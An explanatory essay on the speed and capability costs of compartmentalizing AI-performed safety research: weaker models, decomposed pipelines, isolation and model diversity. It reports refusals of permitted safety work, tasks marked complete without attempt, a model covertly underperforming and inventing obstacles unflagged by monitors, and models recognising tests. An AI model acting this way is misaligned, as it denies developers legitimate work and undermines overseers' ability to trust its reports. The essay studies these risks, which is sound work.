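# What compartmentalizing AI research costs in speed and capability, and whether competing developers will pay

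## What compartmentalizing AI research means and why it has a price

Compartmentalizing AI research means limiting what any one AI model contributes to, sees or can change, so that a bad model spoils only part of the research. Intelligence services and weapons laboratories have long applied the same principle to their staff. It has become relevant to AI because developers now give much of their research to models, including research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Anthropic, for example, uses its existing Claude models to develop their successors. According to Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), Claude models generate training data, write research code, monitor AI agents on the company's systems and assess the alignment of newly trained models.

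All of this work is only as reliable as the model that did it. A model is compromised when people can no longer rely on its work because it has hidden aims, someone tampered with it, or its training left an unnoticed flaw. Safety researchers worry most about scheming, in which an AI appears cooperative while covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

### A safety project with one bad model

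Suppose a company tests whether a new training method makes its models less likely to deceive users. One model does nearly all the work, spending six weeks writing the training code, three weeks running the experiments and one week grading the transcripts. (These figures are invented.) The results look good, so the company adopts the method. It later discovers that the model that did the research was scheming.

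The team must first discard the grades. Regrading the old transcripts wouldn't help, because the same model ran the experiments and may have chosen which runs to keep. Rerunning the experiments wouldn't help either, because the model also wrote the code, and a well-placed bug would produce the same favourable result every time. So the team must redo all ten weeks of work. Later projects that built on the result are also in doubt, as is any model the company trained with the new method. The team can't simply inspect the suspect work and keep what passes, because auditors may not be able to detect sabotage. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors with AI assistance and full records of research projects were scarcely better than chance at telling sabotaged work from honest work.

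If three unrelated models do the three parts instead, the loss depends on which model is bad. If it is the grader, the team can keep the code and the transcripts, and loses one week. If it is the model that ran the experiments, the team can keep the code, and loses four weeks. Only if it is the coder does the team lose all ten weeks, because the experiments and the grading both depended on the code. The average loss over these cases is five weeks, half the loss in the one-model project.

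Dividing the project among three models increases the expected rework, because it gives the company three chances of picking a bad one. If each model has the same small probability *p* of being compromised, the expected rework is 10*p* weeks with one model and about 15*p* with three (10*p* for the coder, 4*p* for the runner, *p* for the grader). But a bad coder no longer grades the results of its own code, so an honest grader has some chance of noticing that they look odd. Also, a company that gives all its safety research to one model can lose all of it in a day, whereas a company that uses several would lose only part and could continue with the rest. Whether these benefits justify the restrictions depends on how likely a bad model is and how much the restrictions slow the work.

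The one-model arrangement is plausible. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could in this way influence the tools meant to measure it. It did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence of coherent dangerous goals in the model, but it warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. Staff relied on the model so heavily because they were short of time, and compartmentalization takes up more time.

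### Copies of one model and a staff of people

A laboratory with fifty human researchers faces a similar risk in principle, since any of them might be dishonest or incompetent. But they grew up in different places, trained under different teachers and want different things. Finding one saboteur is therefore little evidence that the other forty-nine are saboteurs too, and researchers can meaningfully check each other's work.

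Fifty instances of one model are fifty copies of the same trained network. Whatever training left in one of them, it left in all. If a certain kind of task sets off bad behaviour in the instance that writes the code, the same kind of task will probably set it off in the instance that reviews the code, and the reviewer may approve exactly what it should have caught. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading of Anthropic's report on a later model, raises this point about the company's own safety assessment: the models that did the evaluating came largely from the family under evaluation, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. (Models from different developers make some of the same mistakes too, though presumably fewer.)

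People also know more about each other's motives than about an AI's. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that we often have good evidence that a human colleague is mostly trying to do good work, and that such evidence may be harder to get for AIs. Evaluators of research done by AIs must therefore rely more on the output itself.

Carlsmith argues against leaving safety research to people because aligning very capable systems might take a huge amount of difficult work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. If AIs speed up capabilities research while safety research depends on people, safety research falls behind. On this argument, AI labour is valuable chiefly for its speed and scale, so any restriction that slows it down removes part of the reason for using it.

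### How real the threat looks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, ran the most direct test of whether models sabotage research. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the concern that a model might have learned to preserve or extend its own capabilities, or those of its successors, even against its intended purpose. Such a model would have a reason to sabotage research on restraining later models.

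Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in a simulated version of that situation: OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Claude models, namely Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a snapshot of Opus 4.5 from before its release. Each model worked as a coding and research assistant that supposedly ran inside an AI company. A second model played the human users and invented the responses of the computer system. The researchers varied four things:

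- the purpose of the research, which might be to reduce a model's self-preservation or, for comparison, to improve its mathematics;
- the activity, such as generating training data, summarizing experiments or choosing a monitor for live traffic;
- whether the model under modification was the assistant itself or a different one;
- whether the assistant worked alone or with a user.

In every scenario, the assistant could do the job badly on purpose, which would make the model under study change less than the researchers wanted or shift toward the assistant's own values.

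The study found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four. An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs, but people who read a subset of the flagged transcripts judged them all false alarms. Usually, the assistant had a reasonable justification for a second-best choice.

The researchers did find that Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often refused to help with the safety research. The purpose of the work mattered far more than whether the model to be changed was the assistant itself. The models objected, for instance, that some self-preservation is valid, or that a model should not take part in its own training without proper human approval. When they worked alone, both frequently marked tasks as complete without attempting them. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help the institute's staff format some text for the study. This behavior makes more work for a research team, though it is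 not sabotage and an open refusal is easy to see.

The clean result is somewhat reassuring, but a model that schemes competently would sabotage only where it was confident it would not be caught, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their tests might miss it. When asked, the models could also tell that the sabotage scenarios looked more like tests than ordinary work did. Unprompted, the Opus 4.5 snapshot raised the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without explicit reasoning and 17.1% with it. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 appeared not to suspect a test, but this is weak evidence because the researchers could not see its full reasoning. All four models date from 2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

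Treutlein and colleagues instead tested models that they had deliberately trained to sabotage Anthropic. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models and did not flag either of two benign ones. But the researchers had not trained the models to conceal their sabotage, so the result is evidence only about crude sabotage.

A newer report from OpenAI, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, describes the company's flagship model adding needless prerequisites to safety tasks, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. OpenAI then built matched coding tasks and presented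 them either as safety research or as capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had not shown the effect.

None of this is evidence of scheming. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, thinks a simpler explanation is that Astra finds such tasks dubious and does not want to refuse outright. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that OpenAI's engineers suspect the training accidentally rewarded quiet avoidance of contentious topics, and that one grading tool scored covert refusals higher than open ones. The magazine also reports that the first complaints reached the developers in late August 2026 and that OpenAI's tests found eight examples, including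 a failure to fix errors in a training pipeline.

A model's motive hardly matters to a research team. Astra had a flaw that went unnoticed for a time, and extra copies would have had the same flaw, so Astra meets the definition of a compromised model whether or not it has a hidden aim. The case for compartmentalization does not depend on believing that today's models scheme. Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models available when he wrote were scheming.

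### Four restrictions

Developers can limit the damage in four main ways, and each takes something away from the research.

Developers can use weaker models, which are less able to plan sabotage that nobody notices. Older models also have a longer record of use. But weaker models make more mistakes and fail at longer tasks that the best model could finish.

Decomposition splits one task into steps done by separate model calls or separate models. No single step controls the whole result, and Carlsmith points out that an AI with a limited, short-term task need not have the long-range goals that scheming requires. But a later step receives only what passes through the interface between steps, which may not include the original problem.

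Isolation keeps agents from sharing findings, memory, purpose or system access. It is meant to stop a bad agent from misleading the others, coordinating with them or reaching systems it should not access. If the safety framing triggers Astra's behaviour, withholding a task's purpose would presumably help with that too. But isolated agents will repeat one another's failed experiments, and an agent that does not know what its work is for will sometimes solve the wrong problem.

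Model diversity means using models with different training or from different developers, so that they are less likely to fail together. It is the only one of the four that directly addresses the shared flaw. A developer that adopts it must give some of the work to a model other than its best and get different systems to work with each other's output.

A project can combine these restrictions. The invented project with three unrelated models used both decomposition and diversity, and it also used isolation if the grader could not open the code. The losses in speed and capability will combine too, though perhaps not by simple addition.

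### Three kinds of cost

Most obviously, compartmentalized research takes longer to reach the same result. In the invented project, the coder must now write down for the runner what a single model would have kept in memory, and the runner must do the same for the grader. This might lengthen the project from ten weeks to thirteen.

If the deadline is fixed, compartmentalization makes the result worse. The team tests two versions of the training method instead of five, or it accepts noisier grades. Up to a point, the team can trade worse results for a delay, because with more weeks it can usually recover the missing quality.

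Some results, however, become unreachable. Suppose the grader notices strange answers in a few transcripts, and the cause is one line in the code that loads the training data. A researcher who could see both would connect them in an afternoon. If the grader cannot see the code, the coder never reads the transcripts, and they share only scores, they will not find the cause even with extra months, and probably nobody will know there was anything to find.

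This last drawback may affect some research more than others. Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which experiments can test, from conceptual research, which evaluators can do little to check beyond thinking the argument through. A training experiment divides fairly naturally into code, runs and grades, but it is hard to see how to divide a conceptual argument among models that aren't allowed to see each other's parts. People would also have the most trouble spotting sabotage in conceptual work. If this is right, the restrictions most hinder the research that most needs them, but this is conjecture.

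Time is the natural common unit for comparing the losses from compartmentalization. The slowdown factor is the time needed to reach a given research result with compartmentalization, divided by the time needed to reach the same result without it. If a result takes thirteen weeks instead of ten, the factor is 1.3. If a team finishes on schedule but with poorer findings, its factor is above 1, because the calculation must include the time it would need to bring the findings up to standard. A result that becomes unreachable has no finite factor, so an average over finished projects leaves it out and understates the damage.

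The effect of a given slowdown factor on a developer depends on its lead time, which is how long it could stand still before its nearest competitor caught up. A research programme that would take twelve months without restrictions takes fifteen at a slowdown factor of 1.25. A developer six months ahead would still be in front after that delay, but one two months ahead would finish a month behind a rival that did the same work unrestricted. This assumes that the developer holds everything else back until the programme is done. If it compartmentalizes only its safety research and continues building more capable models in the meantime, it keeps its lead, but the safety results arrive three months later relative to the models they were supposed to make safe.

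## The cost of using weaker models

A developer that gives its safety research to a weaker model might choose an older, smaller or open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). The research will then need more attempts, more human help or more time. How much more depends mainly on how long the tasks are and how easily people can tell a good result from a bad one.

### Why weaker models seem safer

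Sabotage that nobody notices takes planning. Developers watch for it partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, so a model that can plan without writing is harder to catch. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured this ability by giving Astra problems to solve without a written chain of thought. Astra could solve about half of the problems that would take a person probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate could be as low as 8 minutes or as high as an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. A model a generation or two older can presumably do much less hidden planning.

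In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue that less capable AIs are also generally easier to oversee on a given task, and so easier to train to do what people want.

OpenAI's experience fits this view, since Astra quietly underperformed on safety research and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scores 166 and Sol 162 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) cites Epoch's estimate that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, Sol is about three and a half months behind Astra. A developer who moved its safety research from Astra to Sol would lose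 little general ability and avoid a known flaw. But this is only one pair of models, and if the flaw came from a training accident, as OpenAI's engineers suspect, the same accident could have happened to the weaker one.

### How far behind older models are

The most familiar measure of the gap between models is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives each model a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures or estimates how long skilled people need for each one. A model's 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier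 AI Models*.

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. On these figures, a developer that goes back one release from Opus 4.6 cuts the length of task its model can manage by more than half, and going back about a year cuts it to about a twelfth.

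The true gaps could be considerably larger or smaller. METR's 95% interval is 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) points out that the interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite has few tasks long enough to challenge such a model, and for most of the long ones METR estimated how long humans take instead of measuring it. In a note for METR (2026), a main author of the original time-horizon study warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

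METR also had to correct a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty that made predicted success fall too slowly as tasks got longer. Removing the penalty in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the January figures do not. The choice of tasks matters more. Without the tasks whose text is public, Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of public optimization problems.

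The suite is now largely too easy to measure the newest models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities still improved exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

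### The price on a four-hour task

METR's formula converts a horizon into a chance of success:

success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's older suite, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. For success to be 80% at 27 minutes, (27/289)^*b* must equal 1/4, so *b* is about 0.58. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a *b* of about 0.6.

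Suppose a developer has a research task that would take a person four hours. If someone notices every failure and the model tries again, the expected number of attempts is one divided by the chance of success. The last two columns show the same calculation with a steeper curve.

| Model | 50% horizon | Success, *b* = 0.58 | Expected attempts | Success, *b* = 0.9 | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
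| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 65% | 1.5 | 73% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 54% | 1.8 | 56% | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 31% | 3.2 | 22% | 4.5 |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody ran the three models on such a task. They depend on the assumption that all models share one slope, which is reasonable because when METR compared ways of fitting its data, a shared slope best predicted the tasks left out of the fit.

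The value of the slope is less certain. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve too shallow over the longer ones. When METR refitted Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, which implies a slope of about 0.9. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. A slope fitted to the whole range therefore probably understates how fast success falls as tasks lengthen to several hours. If so, the loss from using the weakest model is larger than the shallow curve implies.

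With the shallow curve, Claude 3.7 Sonnet needs 2.1 times as many attempts as Opus 4.6 on the four-hour task. On a 15-minute task the ratio is only about 1.3, and on a 40-hour task, which is longer than any in the suite METR used for these figures, it would be about 3.2. A developer can therefore use a weaker model for short tasks at little cost. (Cutting a long task into short ones lets small models do more of it, but the cutting has a price of its own.)

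The same formula can estimate how many attempts open-weight models need. These models usually trail the best closed ones by months rather than years, but a developer might choose one to run on its own machines and study its internals. Frontier horizons have recently doubled about every four months (131 days in METR's data since 2023, 89 days since 2024). If the best closed model has a 12-hour horizon, a model four months behind has a 6-hour horizon and needs 1.8 attempts on the four-hour task instead of 1.5. A model eight months behind needs 2.2 attempts, and one a year behind needs 2.8. These estimates assume that open-weight models are as far behind in horizon as they are in general capability.

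Extra attempts don't always take extra time. If a computer can check the results, the developer can run several copies of the weaker model at once and keep whichever result passes. This mostly takes more computing power, and smaller models can be cheap to run. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra on one coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost per task. But if a person must read each attempt, the amount of reading grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

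### What weaker models cost in practice

The closest thing to a direct measurement is a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR asked people to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training, as much as they could in eight hours of active work. It randomly assigned each person either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so using the older model slowed this task by a factor of about 1.8. If all the work in the invented ten-week safety project slowed down that much, the project would take eighteen weeks.

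The experiment is valuable because only the model differed between the groups. But it was a small test of a method, and its single task was scored by how fast a script ran, which is easy to measure. Much safety research has no comparable score. Another limitation is that the experiment measured active human time, which is not the same as the time until a result arrives.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a wider range of work, estimating how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If every task of a given length were equally hard, the March agents would have needed twice as many attempts as the October agents on the shorter tasks and 2.7 times as many on the longer ones. A developer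 that kept its safety research on models seven months old would face roughly the same increase in attempts. But OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. If they moved on to harder tasks, the figures understate the gain.

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, although Opus 4.6 had reached a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite in February. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that projections from METR's chart greatly overestimate how long a real research task AIs can complete. METR describes its tasks as cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A real four-hour research task may therefore be as hard for an AI as a much longer task in METR's suite. If so, the success rates in the table are too high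 for every model, and the relative cost of the weakest model would be higher than 2.1.

Staff at Anthropic report a similar difference between generations. METR investigated the company's research for eleven weeks, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes its findings. Employees who used the best internal model estimated it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had estimated half that gain. At that ratio, going back to Mythos 5 would double the time their work takes. However, the estimates come from informal polls and interviews, and people are often poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

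OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These are stated preferences, and they probably reflect losing frontier agents altogether more than moving back one version. Still, teams that value frontier agents this highly will not readily switch to weaker ones.

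### When more attempts don't help

A model tends to succeed or fail consistently on a particular task, but the formula treats all four-hour tasks as equally hard for a given model and each attempt as independent. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, it completes 50% of all the tasks with one attempt at each, 58% with two, and at most about 67% with any number. For the third it always fails, the developer needs a stronger model or a person.

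Retrying also works only if somebody notices the failure. Suppose a reviewer approves all good work but catches only four in five failures (these figures are invented for illustration), and the team accepts the first attempt that passes. With the success rates from the shallow curve, about 10% of the results accepted from Opus 4.6 would be wrong, compared with 15% for Opus 4.5 and 31% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team would also underestimate how many attempts the weakest model needs, because it would stop after 2.2 on average instead of the 3.2 needed to get a correct result. Later work would then build on the errors. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work by OpenAI's agents can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

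A weak model can spoil research without any hidden aim. A developer that switches to one to reduce the risk of sabotage may get more ordinary errors. It must judge which would do more harm, considering that sabotage, unlike ordinary errors, is deliberately hidden.

For work that requires judgement, additional attempts may add nothing. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. More designs of the same quality would only have given people more to review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

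Even the best models have trouble with real work, which limits how much a developer loses by choosing a weaker one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If people must do a piece of work whichever model is available, the developer loses nothing by using the weaker model. It loses the most on work that only the best model can do reliably, and there will be more of that work as the best models improve.

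Much useful safety work requires less judgement. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, distinguishes automating procedures that people have already designed from automating research itself, including the ideas. The author argues that current models can already run many established procedures, such as generating tests of how a model behaves or labelling the features that researchers find inside it, but is much more sceptical that they can come up with good research ideas. A model can be less capable than the one whose behaviour it writes tests for, although it is harder for a weaker model to write tests of what a stronger one is able to do. A developer could therefore keep established procedures on an older model with a modest loss of speed or capability, and use its best model, with closer supervision,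 for work that needs new ideas.

### Deferring to weaker AIs on purpose

So far, using weaker models has meant giving up capability for safety, but Greenblatt and Stastny consider a later stage at which weakness may be partly an advantage. They expect that developers will eventually have to defer to AIs, letting them do almost all the work of building and aligning their successors and make strategic decisions that people do not fully check. If that happens, they argue, developers should defer to AIs that are only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research, its implementation and strategy.

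Greenblatt and Stastny argue that the risks grow as capability increases beyond that minimum. More capable AIs are more likely to be scheming without anyone noticing, especially if they do more reasoning without writing it down. They are also harder to align in general, because people can't oversee their work as well. If a developer mistakenly trusts a schemer, it has a better chance of recovering when the schemer is less capable. Greenblatt and Stastny also suspect that AI companies are biased toward building more capable systems, possibly using safety as an excuse, so they favour a strong default of deferring to AIs near the minimum.

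Greenblatt and Stastny mostly dismiss the objection that a weaker AI works more slowly and may miss the deadline, for instance if a reckless competitor is about to build something dangerous. They expect even AIs near the minimum capability to work far faster than people, and they point out that people will need at least a few months to make it safe to defer to AIs, so it hardly matters whether the AIs are 20 or 500 times as fast as people. The weaker AIs could also decide, after long analysis, to defer to stronger ones.

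Whether this reply works depends on how much there is to do. Suppose the preparation takes three months and the remaining work would take people one year. AIs that are 20 times as fast finish it in about 18 days and those that are 500 times as fast in less than a day, so the choice barely affects the total. But if the work would take people 25 years, the slower AIs need 15 months and the faster ones 18 days. A developer with a lead of six months could then not afford the weaker AIs, unless they soon built trustworthy successors or found a way to gain time. Greenblatt and Stastny concede that a more capable AI could be the better choice if deference required a slow process of improvement at the start, but they consider this unlikely. (How much lead time deference needs is a separate uncertainty.)

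Larger models may also scheme less. Scheming may partly result from training tasks that mistakenly reward the wrong behaviour. If larger models learn more from each example, developers can train them on fewer tasks and prepare and grade each one more carefully. A larger model that did scheme would still be more dangerous because it is more capable, but the chance of getting one would be lower. Because nobody knows how the tendency to scheme changes with scale, weaker models' limited capability is a stronger reason to use them than any expectation that they scheme less.

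The argument has little direct bearing on the research developers now give to AIs, because people still check much of that work. Greenblatt and Stastny accept that before deference it may be worth using AIs well above the minimum, if developers can do so safely and get substantially more safety research out of them. They suggest that AIs fit for deference should match top human experts in safety research and judgement. Judging by how METR's staff rated the evaluations that models designed, even the best of those models probably fell short of that minimum, and a weaker one would fall further short.

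## The cost of dividing a task into separate steps

Weaker models do short tasks almost as well as stronger models do, so a developer may want to cut a long research task into short steps and give each step to a separate model call. Most of the resulting loss in speed and capability comes from the handoffs between steps.

### One problem in four steps

In an invented example, a team has 600 transcripts. One grader reads 40% of them, and a second reads 25% of the rest. The first grader leaves 360, the second reads 90 of those, and 270 remain unread.

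Now suppose that four separate calls solve the problem, and that each call after the first sees only the previous call's output.

1. The first call reads the problem and lists the numbers and the question: 600 transcripts, 40%, 25%, find the number unread.
2. The second call turns the list into an expression. Nothing in the list tells it that the 25% applies only to the transcripts left over, so it writes 600 × (1 − 0.40 − 0.25).
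3. The third call computes 210.
4. The fourth call puts 210 into the required format.

Every call followed its instructions, but the answer is wrong because the list left out the words that connected the two percentages, and no later call could recover them. A reviewer who checked the arithmetic in the third step would find it correct. Repeating the last three steps would not help, since they would start from the same list.

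### How much accuracy the interfaces cost

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much accuracy pipelines of this kind lose. They ran 21 open-weight models from nine organisations on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM-Hard (school word problems with awkward numbers) and MATH-500 (competition problems). They tested each combination of model, benchmark and pipeline on 200 problems. They compared a version of each pipeline in which only the first step receives the problem with one in which every step does, keeping the model, steps, instructions and output limit the same. The decomposition tax is the accuracy when every step receives the problem minus the accuracy when only the first does.

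Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, had the largest tax in the main set of tests. On MATH-500, its four-step pipeline solved 15.0% of the problems under the restriction and 55.5% when every step could see the problem, a tax of 40.5 points. The same model solved 79.5% in a single call, so dividing the task lowered its score by 24 points even when every step could see the problem.

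Of the 20 models compared, 17 scored clearly lower on MATH-500 with the restricted four-step pipeline than with a single call, and 16 did so on GSM-Hard. One other model could not take long enough inputs for a fair comparison. Where a single call clearly beat the restricted pipeline, showing the problem to every step closed a median of 63% of the gap.

Dividing the task into separate steps lowered the three newest models' MATH-500 scores by an average of 23 points, compared with 34 for three older models in the study. The table shows the newest models alongside Gemma-3-12B.

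| Model | Only the first step sees the problem | Every step sees it | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

If a team could detect every failure and retry, Gemma-4-12B would need about 2.2 attempts per problem in the restricted pipeline, compared with 1.2 when using a single call. The pipeline would probably need more attempts than this estimate, because an interface that drops the same words each time will make every attempt fail.

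A pipeline that repeats the problem at every step also gives the model more text, and the extra length might help by itself. To test this, Bu and colleagues replaced all but at most one word of the repeated problem with blanks. On GSM-Hard, the three models tested did no better than under the restriction, even though the blanks preserved at least 60% of the extra length. The loss in accuracy came from withholding the problem's content. Showing the later steps half of the problem's words recovered almost none of the loss, and showing them three quarters recovered between 15% and 40%. A developer that hides the sensitive part of a task and passes on the rest might therefore lose nearly as much accuracy as one that passes on nothing, though blanking out words is cruder than careful redaction.

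A better instruction can avoid much of the loss. In a separate three-step pipeline, Gemma-3-12B lost 36.5 points when the first step had to list the numerical quantities and the question. When the instruction also asked for "every relationship stated between them", the loss fell to 7.0 points. The addition helped all nine models on MATH-500 and three of four on GSM-Hard. With it, the first call in the invented problem would have written down that the 25% applies to the transcripts the first grader left.

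The benefit of repeating the problem also depends on which step receives it. In pipelines with a single lossy interface between two later steps, repeating the problem to the step after the interface helped more than repeating it to the step before, for all seven models. On MATH-500, repeating it only to the earlier step was slightly worse than not repeating it at all.

The most effective way to recover the accuracy lost by dividing a task is to include the original problem in every step, but this reveals the task's purpose to every model. A developer that only wants to keep any one model from controlling the whole result can accept this and recover much of the accuracy. If the developer also wants to conceal the task's purpose, it can't use this method and has to accept the full loss of accuracy.

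A developer also can't easily predict the loss from a plan of the pipeline. Bu and colleagues had registered a rule in advance that a lossy interface would hurt a step that may only write down an expression, but not a step that may reason for itself. They sealed their predictions before running two new pipelines, and the rule failed. In one of them, on GSM-Hard, Gemma-3-12B lost 46 points at the step that could reason and 9 at the step that could not. They now recommend measuring the loss one step at a time.

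These figures are a poor guide to what frontier models would lose on research. The paper is still under review, its models have between 1 and 24 billion parameters, and its problems are short enough to fit in a single call. Each step also receives the output of only the step before it, while many real pipelines would preserve earlier outputs too. On the one task outside mathematics that Bu and colleagues could measure cleanly, a letter puzzle, the tax was smaller in all four comparisons, though these covered only two models. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a Claude model answer ordinary questions by first answering subquestions. Its accuracy was 85.6% when it answered the subquestions in one context and 81.8% when it answered each in a new one. The two methods differed in both the number of calls and what each call could see, so the loss of 3.8 points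 can't be attributed to the interfaces alone.

### A million steps without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading 2025 models that tried to write out all the moves themselves could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but almost always failed with more.

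In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle by giving each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the disks' current position and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next call.

For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. If one answer in a thousand were wrong, a million moves chosen without voting would contain about a thousand errors. Voting would reduce the chance of choosing a wrong move to about one in a billion, even if all the wrong answers agreed with each other, so the whole solution would be free of errors about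 99.9% of the time.

The puzzle is unusually well suited to this method. The position of the disks is the only information a later step needs from earlier ones, so nothing necessary is lost between steps. Every step has one correct answer, which makes votes easy to compare, and a small model finds it nearly every time. The prompt already contains the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the model doesn't need to find one. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and they tested only whether models can carry out a plan. They consider it an open question which important problems cannot be divided into steps this small.

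Research steps often lack these properties. Two good experiment designs will rarely match word for word, so a simple vote won't work unless a judge decides which designs are equivalent. Votes among copies of one model also cannot correct a flaw the copies share.

Meyerson and colleagues see a safety benefit in tiny steps, since a call that is given little information and makes only a small decision is easier to audit and has less opportunity to collude with others. Their puzzle is close to an ideal case for compartmentalization because no call could influence more than one move, and the restriction improved the result.

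### Moving work out of the model

Another way to divide a task is to give parts of it to ordinary code. Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, tried this with a program that edits 3D scenes from written requests. The program must identify the objects a request refers to, choose the operation, extract the values, split requests that contain several operations, and name objects that have no label.

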